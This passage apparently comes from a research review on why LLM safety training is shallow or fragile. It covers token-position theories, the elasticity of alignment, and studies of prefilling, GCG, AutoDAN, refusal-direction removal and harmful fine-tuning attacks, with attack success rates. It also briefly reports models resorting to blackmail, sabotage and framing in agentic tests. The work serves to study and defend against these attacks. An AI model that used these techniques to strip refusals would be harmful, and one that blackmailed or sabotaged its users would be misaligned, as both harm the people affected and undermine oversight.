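The toy results are more useful as advice about method. A researcher who claims that safety training does or doesn't reach some new situation should repeat the test with reworded prompts, other learning rates and more than one model. The language experiment is also a simple illustration of why varied training data matters. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. When they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to Claude's harmlessness training, performance on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

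### The comparison with a high-school ethics class

One alignment researcher ranks training methods from shallow to deep. The shallowest is like making a pupil write "I won't do X" a hundred times. A high-school ethics class is somewhat deeper, and an upbringing in which parents teach and reward the same values for years is deeper still. The deepest is a hypothetical form of reinforcement learning that judges everything the model does with a perfect reward. The researcher thinks current alignment training is closest to the ethics class, because nearly all of a model's training is pretraining and practice at tasks such as coding and mathematics, which have little to do with ethics. This view rests on the hypothesis that a model's values come mostly from the training that gave it its abilities.

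The evidence that the share of training matters most is mixed. In support of it, OpenAI's documents about aligned AIs had almost no lasting effect on agents after extensive training in reasoning, and Claude 4's chat-based safety training did not prevent blackmail. But Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate fell from 22 to about 1 per cent after training on only three million tokens of advice, a tiny share of its total training. If share mattered most, so little training should not have had such a large effect on an agent with tools.

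Another researcher has suggested that the similarity of training examples to real use matters more than their share of training. That would explain why chat training failed to carry over to agentic use in Claude 4, but not why training on examples of advice in chat later worked better than training on close imitations of the test. The content of the examples seems to matter at least as much as either factor, especially whether they give reasons that also apply in other situations.

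The hypothesis is about what happens when training for ability dominates, and the experiments on Claude hardly test that. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and chat examples lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. A stronger test would train the same model at length on coding and research, then measure its behaviour during days of autonomous work.

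## Mathematical explanations of shallow or fragile safety training

One informal explanation of shallow safety training is that a model's values depend on the share of training devoted to them. Other researchers have tried to derive shallowness or fragility mathematically. Most of this work concerns token position and tries to explain Qi and colleagues' finding that aligned and base models differ mainly over the first few tokens. One theory concerns fine-tuning, and another measures how much information it takes to change a model's behaviour by any method.

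### No gradient after harm is decided

Training adjusts a model's weights by following a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would most improve the training objective. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, asks which token positions contribute to this gradient. The objective is to minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)]+D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{base}})$$

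Harm(*y*) is a score from 0 to 1 for the model's complete answer *y*, λ sets how heavily harm counts, and the second term penalises departures from the base model. This is a simplified version of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the harm to expect after the first *t* tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might finish. Young proves that position *t* contributes

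$$G_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm. In words, training acts on a position only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If the first *k* tokens always settle the harm score, *h<sub>t</sub>* stays constant after position *k*, and its covariance with anything is zero. Young calls the smallest such *k* the harm horizon and concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation.

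A second result covers answers whose harm is settled less abruptly. Young defines the harm information at a position as the average squared change in expected harm when the model writes the token there. The gradient at that position is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information. The earlier three-token example shows how harm information behaves if a complete harmful answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

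| Harm information | Base model | Shallow model |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.105 | 0.00066 |
| Second token | 0.058 | 0.00007 |
| Third token | 0.065 | 0.00008 |

Harm is undecided until the third token, so the zero-gradient theorem does not apply to any of the three positions. At the start of training, the later tokens carry more than half of the harm information. But the objective averages over answers that the model itself generates. Once training makes the first harmful token rare, the model rarely reaches the second, and the harm information there falls about 800-fold. Training can therefore stall at a shallow solution even when harm is not decided early.

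This matters because the exact condition is unlikely to hold in practice. Some of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasive prompts opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, so their first tokens did not determine whether they were harmful. The horizon also depends on how the judge classifies incomplete answers. If an answer that breaks off after a harmful paragraph counts as safe, later tokens still affect the verdict.

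Young's main proof treats each position as if it had its own parameters, but a real model uses the same weights at every position, so training on early tokens can accidentally change late predictions. An appendix proves that these changes are uncorrelated with harm beyond the horizon. This follows almost automatically because expected harm no longer varies there, and the changes could still happen to make refusals more likely. Young suggests measuring both the divergence and the probability of a refusal after harmful text, which would show whether a late divergence is related to safety.

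The proposed remedy is a recovery penalty. The developer supplies harmful openings and penalises the model at each position for giving too little probability to tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution adds a constant β to the log-odds of recovery:

$$\log\frac{P^*}{1-P^*}=\log\frac{P_{\text{base}}}{1-P_{\text{base}}}+\beta$$

With β = 5, a 1 per cent chance of recovery becomes 60 per cent, but a 0.01 per cent chance becomes only about 1.5 per cent. Young acknowledges that the penalty may have to be impractically large deep inside a harmful answer, where the base model almost never recovers.

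### Text that is already predictable

Lyu and colleagues give a different reason for weak training at late positions. They analyse supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from prepared responses. Their central assumption, autoregressive consistency, is that for any small ε there is a position *t<sub>c</sub>* after which

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon$$

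for every response in the safety data, whether it is a refusal or a harmful answer. After a long enough opening, in other words, the base model is nearly certain of each next token.

Supervised training raises the score of the correct token in proportion to one minus its current probability, so a token with probability 0.2 gets 80 times the increase of one with probability 0.99. If the base model can already complete a refusal that begins "I cannot help with", training on the rest of the refusal changes it very little.

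One formal definition of shallow alignment has two parts. Up to some early position, the aligned model's predictions must be close to the safety data, as measured by KL divergence. After some later position, they must be within a small distance of the base model's predictions. The accompanying proof assumes the first part and shows that training on consistent data leads to the second.

The theorem applies only to a limited amount of training, because the largest step size it allows is inversely proportional to the number of steps. Within that limit, late predictions stay nearly unchanged, but the theorem doesn't show that they would stay so however long training continued.

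The assumption is also stronger than the evidence for it. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, two Llama base models became more confident after the first few tokens and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues call this a "soft" version of the assumption and argue that exact-token probabilities around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. But at 0.5, the gradient on the correct token's logit is still half its maximum size, so predictability alone would weaken training on later tokens without stopping it.

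The team also tested the theory's prediction that a harmful passage can redirect a response even after a refusal has begun. With 50 harmful tokens, a Llama-2 model trained to recover from harmful openings failed 9.0 per cent of the time when the tokens came first and 22.3 per cent when they followed part of a refusal. The recovery training had helped in both cases, but less in the second, which it did not cover. Training on harmful passages at varied positions cut the failure rate in the second case to 3.4 per cent.

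### Refusal as a state that the model cannot leave

In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to calculate how deep alignment should be. They treat a language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A state is all the text in the model's context window, and each new token moves the model to another state. The model counts as safely aligned if its probability of ever reaching a harmful state is below a chosen limit. Safety depth is the position in the output where the model refuses.

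The analysis assumes that refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model that has refused never goes on to produce harmful text. It also assumes that fine-tuning adds a series of shrinking adjustments to the table of transition probabilities, each favouring refusal. With a discount factor γ, which sets how quickly the adjustments shrink, the main theorem gives the number of training steps *T* after which the model leaves a refusal state with probability at most δ:

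$$T>\frac{\log(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\log\gamma}-1$$

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this gives 65 steps. The theorem also requires the learning rate to exceed a minimum. But in the paper's two-state example, adding up the adjustments at the chosen learning rate gives a "probability" above 1.4. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the values can leave the valid range and rescale them in their simulations, so the convergence depends partly on rescaling that the theorem doesn't include.

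Using the result to choose a depth has a more basic problem. The paper defines the optimal depth as the highest-numbered refusal state that meets its conditions on the number of steps and the learning rate, but neither condition makes a refusal at token 200 harder to learn than one at token 2. The required number of steps is the same for every refusal state, and the minimum learning rate depends on the transition probabilities, not on how far into the response the state lies. The assumption that refusal is absorbing also fails when an attacker can insert text after a refusal has begun.

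Another result concerns ensembles, in which several models answer and the system combines their outputs. For majority voting among *W* models to keep the overall risk below ε, each model's risk *p* may be as high as

$$p\le\frac12-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2W}}$$

If the overall failure rate is limited to 10 per cent, each model can fail about 2 per cent of the time in a group of five, and about 29 per cent of the time in a group of 25. Width, or the number of models, can therefore make up for shallow alignment. However, such a bound assumes that the models fail independently, and models with similar training are likely to fail on the same requests.

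The team also tested training data that rotates the order of harmful and refusing phrases. A small Gemma model trained on this data had an average safety score of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for ordinary deep alignment, as judged by a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The later conference version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports improvements in six models. These results support the training method more than the theory, because they do not test whether the formula predicts the best depth.

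### Learning that stops too early

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training only partly changes a model's predictions for later tokens. They reason that early tokens get stronger gradients because they depend on less context and influence everything that follows, while the training signal weakens for later tokens.

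They do not prove this, and the four figures in their paper show predictions and attack results, not gradient sizes. Distance alone is also a doubtful explanation, because pretraining uses the same next-token objective and models still learn to predict tokens far into long documents. Some property of safety data, such as the predictability that Lyu and colleagues describe, must make late positions different.

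Bach and colleagues use the number of base-favoured tokens as a sign of incomplete learning. These are tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. On harmful requests they found about 45 at the first few positions and 35 after position 15, compared with 30 and 25 on harmless requests. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words. But the count is hard to interpret as a measure of incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to one, so any two models whose probabilities differ must have some base-favoured tokens. The count was also highest at the start, where safety training had changed the model most.

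Their remedy worked considerably better than this argument might suggest. They trained models on harmful examples with a penalty on the strongest base-favoured tokens, and with a teacher whose token scores were

$$\text{teacher}=1.2\times\text{aligned}-0.2\times\text{base}$$

If the aligned model gives a token a score of 3 and the base model gives it 1, the teacher gives it 3.4. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 90.1 to 14.8 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1 to 16.4 per cent on Qwen3-8B, and scores on tests of general ability changed little. On Qwen2.5-7B the success rate fell less, from 85.9 to 44.3 per cent.

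### Whether "impossible" and "incomplete" conflict

Young claims that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, whereas Bach and colleagues say that standard training left it incomplete. These claims seem to contradict each other, since an incomplete process could presumably be completed.

| | Young | Lyu and colleagues | Bach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training analysed | Penalty on the harm of answers that the model writes | Learning from prepared responses | Next-token training in general |
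| Why late positions learn little | Harm no longer depends on the next token | The base model already predicts the next token | The gradient fades with distance |
| Support | Proof of a zero gradient beyond the horizon | Proof of a small gradient during limited training | Argument and indirect measurements |
| Would more of the same training help? | No | The theorem does not cover this | Yes, if the signal is only weak |

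The experiments are consistent with both claims. Bach and colleagues changed the training objective rather than running the original training for longer. They added a new penalty, trained on harmful text, and used a teacher that goes beyond the aligned model in the direction away from the base model. Young's theorem does not apply to the new objective, and the success of that objective fits Young's conclusion that depth requires a different one from the original.

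The two explanations still differ on what would happen if a developer continued the original training. Young's implies no safety-related gain beyond the harm horizon, while a gradient that merely fades should produce slow gains. The remedy alone can't show which is right. A direct test would continue training for much longer, with the same objective and kind of data, and regularly measure how often the model refuses after harmful openings of different lengths.

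The word "standard" can also mislead, because Qi and colleagues' recovery examples deepen alignment with an ordinary supervised loss. They change the text that comes before the refusal. The base model assigns low probability to a refusal after 50 harmful tokens, so on Lyu and colleagues' account, training on one produces a large gradient. On Young's account, the examples act as a recovery penalty. A few hundred examples of this new kind may therefore deepen alignment even when more data of the usual kind would not.

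Protection late in an answer is still possible even when the training signal there is weak. *Any-Depth Alignment* attributes the effect of reinserting assistant headers to their repeated use in ordinary refusal training. Reinserting them returns the model to a position where training did act, without a new training objective.

### Elasticity and the size of the training data

None of these arguments explains why fine-tuning on a few examples can undo refusals. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models are elastic, meaning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining because the pretraining dataset is so much larger than the alignment dataset.

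One measure of how well a model has learned a dataset is how far the model could compress it. A token that the model predicts with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to store, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and one with probability one eighth takes three. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, so better prediction gives a lower rate. The rate is then normalised to make different datasets comparable.

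The theorem considers a large dataset *D*<sub>1</sub>, standing for pretraining, a small one *D*<sub>2</sub>, standing for alignment, and a much smaller disturbance *D*<sub>3</sub>, standing for later fine-tuning. As the disturbance grows, the normalised compression rates change in the proportion

$$\frac{\text{change for }D_2}{\text{change for }D_1}\approx C\,\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where *C* is a constant. The changes are inversely related to dataset size. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and alignment used one billion, the fit to the alignment data would change about 10,000 times as fast, apart from the constant. Ji and colleagues compare this with two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

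The proof assumes that the model is trained on all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on one after another, and fine-tuning does not normally revisit the pretraining text. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items have most of the weight, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this second assumption the main theoretical limitation. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a higher normalised rate means better or worse compression, so the theorem supports the relative size of the two changes more clearly than their direction.

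Their experiments test elasticity in two ways. First, they saved models at successive stages of fine-tuning, then trained later models on earlier models' responses and earlier models on later models' responses. Training a later model on an earlier one's responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, sometimes by a clear margin (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes by almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). Second, they trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster before the decline slowed, and they could end up less safe than models trained on fewer. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

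The last finding does not follow from the theorem, which gives only a ratio. Taken at face value, the formulas in its proof imply that, for a fixed alignment dataset, a given disturbance changes the fit to the alignment data *less* when there is more pretraining data. The spring analogy may therefore describe the experiments better than it explains them.

Elasticity also appears outside safety training. The team found the same pattern when they reversed the order in an experiment on film reviews, training models to write negative text first and positive text second. They say cost prevented them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment. Their results make it plausible that recent, small amounts of training are easy to undo, but cannot be used to predict how many harmful examples would remove refusals from a given model.

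### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. By "alignment" they mean adapting the model to follow instructions in general, not training it to refuse in particular. Their main evidence was that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a good assistant.

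Other researchers supported the hypothesis by changing very few parameters, or by using only a careful prompt. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. The two sides had no common measure, and no agreed meaning for "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply one. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

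$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min\{\text{length}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The length excludes the weights, which the program receives as an input, and standard software libraries, so it measures only the added information. The hypothesis is then that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be very complex without the model.

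A program can adapt the model in any of the three ways that researchers had treated separately:

| Method | What the program has to contain |
|---|---|
| Few examples | The training examples, compressed, and code to fine-tune the model on them |
| Few parameters | The added weights and code to attach them |
| Prompting alone | The prompt, compressed, and code to put it before each question |

Prompts, training examples and added weights all have a length in bits, so they can go on the same graph of length against score. In the experiments, prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones and added weights among the longest. A small share of parameters can still be a lot of information. Even compressed to one bit per parameter, the change from fine-tuning a model with three billion parameters takes up three billion bits, about 100 times the size of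 the largest full training dataset in the study.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three base models on school mathematics, English-to-French translation and instruction following. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2 per cent on the mathematics test. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks, and Olmo 3 reached 78.4 per cent with a program of about that size. Further gains were hard to find even with far longer programs. Both sides could therefore be right, since a good score may require very little information while the best possible score requires much more.

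The team reports the whole curve instead of setting a threshold for "superficial", because they see no principled way to choose one length and one score. The curve gives only upper limits on length, since no procedure can find the shortest program in every case and a shorter one may always exist.

### Could program length compare ways of removing refusal?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to assess how much an open-weight model helps with unsafe tasks, but they did not test this. Applying it to the removal of refusals is a further inference. The task would be to make an aligned model fulfil a stated share of harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. The measure would be the length of the shortest program that does so.

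Rough calculations suggest that this would change how some earlier results compare, because the share of weights changed is a poor guide to the information needed. A refusal direction in a model with 4,096 numbers per token takes about eight kilobytes to store at 16 bits per number, even though removing it permanently can change over a third of the weights. Controlling a single neuron takes only its location and a value, so the surrounding code would be most of the program. A list of which 3 per cent of seven billion weights to delete would take roughly 170 megabytes, even with optimal compression, if their positions followed no pattern. A program could avoid the list by storing the scoring method and its data and recomputing which weights to delete.

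Measured by program length, an edit to one neuron, ten fine-tuning examples and a jailbreak prompt would all be comparable. But length doesn't capture how hard an attack is to carry out, since a very short program may take a long search to find, and not every attacker can edit the weights. It also doesn't measure how far into a response refusal extends, or whether refusal carries over to new situations.

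As with fine-tuning, being able to remove refusal with a short program would show that it is unusually superficial only if other trained behaviours, such as answering in complete sentences, took longer programs to remove. Adding something that looks like refusal can also take very little information. In the 2024 experiments, starting a Llama-2 base model's responses with the 25 characters "I apologize, but I cannot" stopped nearly all of its harmful answers.

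## Studies that measure several kinds of depth in the same model

Most of the evidence on depth comes from studies that measure only one sense of it. One team compares token positions in Llama-2, another fine-tunes Llama-3 and a third attacks Claude with prompts, and each uses its own harmful requests and judge. Differences in their results may come from the models or the judges, so comparing the studies can't show whether safety training that is deep in one sense tends to be deep in the others.

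Arditi and colleagues started with a Llama-3 8B chat model that refused 95 per cent of harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction cut this to 1 per cent, and fine-tuning the model instead cut it to zero. The model was clearly weak against both interventions, but it could have been weak for two unrelated reasons, so these results are not enough to show that the weaknesses are connected.

To test whether two kinds of depth are associated, researchers can train a model to be deeper in one sense and see whether it also becomes deeper in the other. They can also measure both kinds in many models and check whether the models that score well on one also score well on the other. The first method gives better evidence about causes, provided that the training changes little else.

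### A Llama-2 model with deeper refusals

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Qi and colleagues took the Llama-2 model they had trained to recover from harmful openings and tested what else had improved.

They used two attacks besides prefilling. One, GCG, adds an optimised string to the request. The other samples many replies at different randomness settings and keeps the most harmful. They also fine-tuned the original and deepened models on the same data, then repeated the harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled.

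| Test | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised string, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Optimised string, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on an obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

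The deepened model did better in every row, but it still fulfilled more than half of the requests after harmful fine-tuning. So token-position depth and fine-tuning resistance were related in this model, though deeper refusals were far from enough to withstand a deliberate attack.

The deepened model may resist optimised strings better because it can change course after an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is". GCG searches only for a string that makes such an opening likely. The team ran a new search against each model, so the improvement isn't just due to old strings failing on a new model. But an attacker who optimised for a longer stretch of harmful text might do better against the deepened model.

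The deepened model had also received extra safety training that the original had not, so some of the improvement may come from the additional refusal training and not from its depth. A fairer control would be a copy of the original trained on the same 256 harmful requests with ordinary refusals only.

### A Gemma model that gained much less

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma 2 with similar recovery training. This model resisted long prefills better than the original, but it did no better against AutoDAN, an attack that paraphrases harmful requests. AutoDAN succeeded on 94 per cent of the 50 test requests against the retrained model and 92 per cent against the original, a difference of one request.

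Mismatched generalisation may explain why the Gemma model started to answer. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that jailbreak prompts produce activations very similar to those for harmless requests, so the changes that safety training made to the weights don't affect how the model processes them. Stronger attacks produced activations even closer to the harmless ones. This would not explain why the Gemma model failed to stop once its answer had become plainly harmful.

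The two studies' results on harmless fine-tuning also seem to conflict, but the tests differed. After training on dialogue summaries, the deepened Llama-2 model lost almost no safety on plain harmful requests. Brief training on harmless instructions removed most of the deepened Gemma model's refusals on requests where the answer already contained 100 harmful tokens. Both results could be true of a single model if it can lose its ability to recover midway through an answer while still refusing at the start.

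### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also examined which token positions a fine-tuning attack changes. They fine-tuned the original Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 after two training steps, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six. The training gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the answers, and the model's predictions also changed most there.

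Training on harmless data showed a similar pattern. Chat training makes a model assign very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in a task dataset usually go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large updates at the first tokens, which may disrupt refusals because they begin there too. Training on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate to 22.1 per cent within 10 steps, and continuing past 600 steps raised it only to 25.5 per cent.

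These measurements show that the opening tokens change most, but not that the change is what removes the refusals. To test that, the team designed a training objective that limits how far each position can move. It multiplies the usual gradient at position *t* by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained, and a larger β<sub>*t*</sub> means a tighter limit. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.02 at the third position, where training nearly stops, and about 0.89 at the tenth, where training continues almost as normal.

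With this constraint, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Loosening the constraint to 0.1 at the first five tokens, the setting already used for all later tokens, raised the rate to 86.2 per cent. This is strong evidence that the attack depended on changing the opening tokens. The tight setting of 2 at every token cut the rate to 0.5 per cent, but the model then learned almost nothing from school mathematics problems, with an accuracy of 2.1 per cent.

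However, the constraint does not restrict the first updates, because the model starts out identical to the aligned one and every multiplier is therefore 1. The team also used a common practice called warm-up, starting with very small updates and making them larger over the first ten.

| Data used to fine-tune Llama-2 | Ordinary | Ordinary, with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
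| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |

For the dialogue summaries, warm-up provided nearly all the protection and the constraint added almost none. This fits the idea that a few oversized early updates cause much of the damage from harmless data. For the harmful examples, warm-up did not help without the constraint.

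The constraint protects a model only if the defender controls the fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose it on every customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary objective instead. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a fine-tuning attack that acts beyond the opening tokens, with success rates of 57 per cent against GPT-4o and 72 per cent against Claude Haiku.

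One response is to protect particular words instead of particular positions. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* does this by limiting how much fine-tuning changes safety-related tokens. The paper tests the method on training data in which a stock refusal comes before the harmful content. After ordinary fine-tuning, harmful response rates on three benchmarks ranged from 57 to 97 per cent. With the method they were between 3 and 6 per cent, slightly higher than when the data contained no such refusals.

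### Models hardened against fine-tuning

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested whether training a model to resist fine-tuning also protects it against other kinds of tampering. They tested two defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM is meant to arrange the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general abilities.

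They attacked the models by editing the weights to remove the refusal direction, which requires no training. On AdvBench, this raised the attack success rate from 0 to 96 per cent for SEAM, from 4 to 62 per cent for TAR, and from 5 to 97 per cent for the undefended model. Prefilling a short agreeable phrase raised the rate to only 7 per cent for SEAM and 13 per cent for TAR.

The scoring favoured the attacker because it counted a request as fulfilled if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. When one version was chosen in advance using other requests, the SEAM model fulfilled 84 per cent of AdvBench requests but 8 per cent of those from HarmBench, another benchmark. With five versions, the rates were 95 and 90 per cent, so an attacker would need only a few attempts. The results for TAR are less certain, because the paper gives its AdvBench rate as 62 per cent in one table and 68 per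 cent in another.

A separate experiment compared both kinds of tampering on BeaverTails requests. It included the team's own defence, ART, which trains a model against simulated removal of the refusal direction.

| Defence | Success after fine-tuning | Success after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
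| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART is a better example than SEAM of a model that resists one attack and fails against another. ART cut the success of direction removal by 34 percentage points but did nothing against fine-tuning, whereas SEAM barely resisted fine-tuning in this test. TAR gave some protection against both, which suggests that the two kinds of resistance overlap a little. The extent of the overlap is hard to judge because TAR's rate for direction removal on the same benchmark was only 26 per cent in the paper's main experiment.

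Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence that suppresses harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge will remain open to simple attacks. Their results support this for the defences they tested, but they had no model without that knowledge for a direct comparison.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Measuring a correlation between two kinds of resistance requires many more models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made 64 by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving the model at eight stages of each training run, then added a published TAR model. The unlearning was meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge, which they tried to recover with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

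A model's resistance to one attack helped predict its resistance to others. In a principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for shared patterns, three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the results. Models that were less resistant to prompts also tended to be less resistant to pruning, disturbed activations and fine-tuning on harmless text. The results for fine-tuning on biology papers differed from those for the other attacks.

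Fine-tuning was also a much stronger attack than prompting. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two such fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt. It also matched or beat a private prompting attack developed at the UK AI Security Institute in 60 models. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve.

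A cautious estimate isn't necessarily a good prediction. Representation rerouting, also known as Circuit Breakers, was the method that best balanced unlearning with general ability. Its model correctly answered 26 per cent of the biology questions before any attack, 28 per cent under the best prompt attack and 66 per cent after the best tampering. The prompt attacks alone would have suggested that the knowledge was almost gone. Nasr and colleagues later defeated Circuit Breakers with stronger prompts, which suggests that the tampering result was a useful warning, although their test measured harmful answers and not biological knowledge.

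The 65 models are not independent evidence, because they all descend from one model and groups of eight come from the same training run. The team repeated the exercise with nine Llama-3 models, eight of which other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning was again usually stronger than prompts. The researchers found no clear correlation between the two, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

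### Longer refusals and the refusal direction

The wording of refusals may affect how easily an edit can remove them. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated trace in the activations. They trained three small models to respond to harmful requests with a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then an explanation of why the request was wrong. The table shows how often each model still refused after the researchers removed its refusal direction.

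| Model | Original | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

This large effect suggests that the form of a response is related to how concentrated refusal is in the activations. But the experiment changed several things at once. The new refusals were longer and more varied and came later in the response, and the models had also trained on 4,289 additional harmful requests. The researchers did not measure token-position depth, so it is unknown whether that changed too.

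They argue that the longer refusals keep harmful and harmless requests apart in the activations even after the edit. This explanation fits two of the models better than the third. After the edit, the distance between the two groups of requests was greater in the retrained Qwen models than in the originals. In Llama-2 it was smaller in the retrained model (61, compared with 83 in the original), even though the retrained model was the one that kept refusing. The edit also damaged the retrained models more than the originals. For example, the retrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

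### Three training methods in three models

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared how different training methods affect where a model computes refusal and how well that refusal withstands attack. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised training on refusals and helpful answers, the same training with written reasoning added about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

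They then measured how often 2,000 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded against each model, and how often each model mistakenly refused 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the mistaken refusal rate.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
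| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO gave the most resistance to these jailbreaks in all three models. The team describes the training data as matched, but ORPO was trained on 11,179 prompts and the other methods on 20,000, because ORPO needs a pair of responses to every prompt. This difference may explain some of ORPO's advantage.

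The researchers measured how concentrated refusal was by activation patching one attention head or MLP at a time. Ordinary supervised training and ORPO both left refusal in Gemma spread fairly evenly over the components examined, yet jailbreaks succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time against one of the resulting models and 3.4 per cent against the other. In Llama, reasoning training made a single MLP dominant, but a second set of attacks succeeded against that model only 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent for the model given ordinary supervised training. Spreading refusal over more components was therefore not enough to stop jailbreaks, and a model could gain some protection without it.

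Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of the supervised Llama and Gemma models against role play and similar attacks to a concentration of refusal in attention heads. That may be right for Llama, but their measurements show that refusal is spread evenly in Gemma. They also measured only the five layers with the largest effects in each model, so refusal could be more or less concentrated in other layers.

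Layer location explained even less of the difference in jailbreak success. Activation patching peaked in late layers under all three methods, yet the success rate of jailbreaks ranged from 3.4 to 47.8 per cent.

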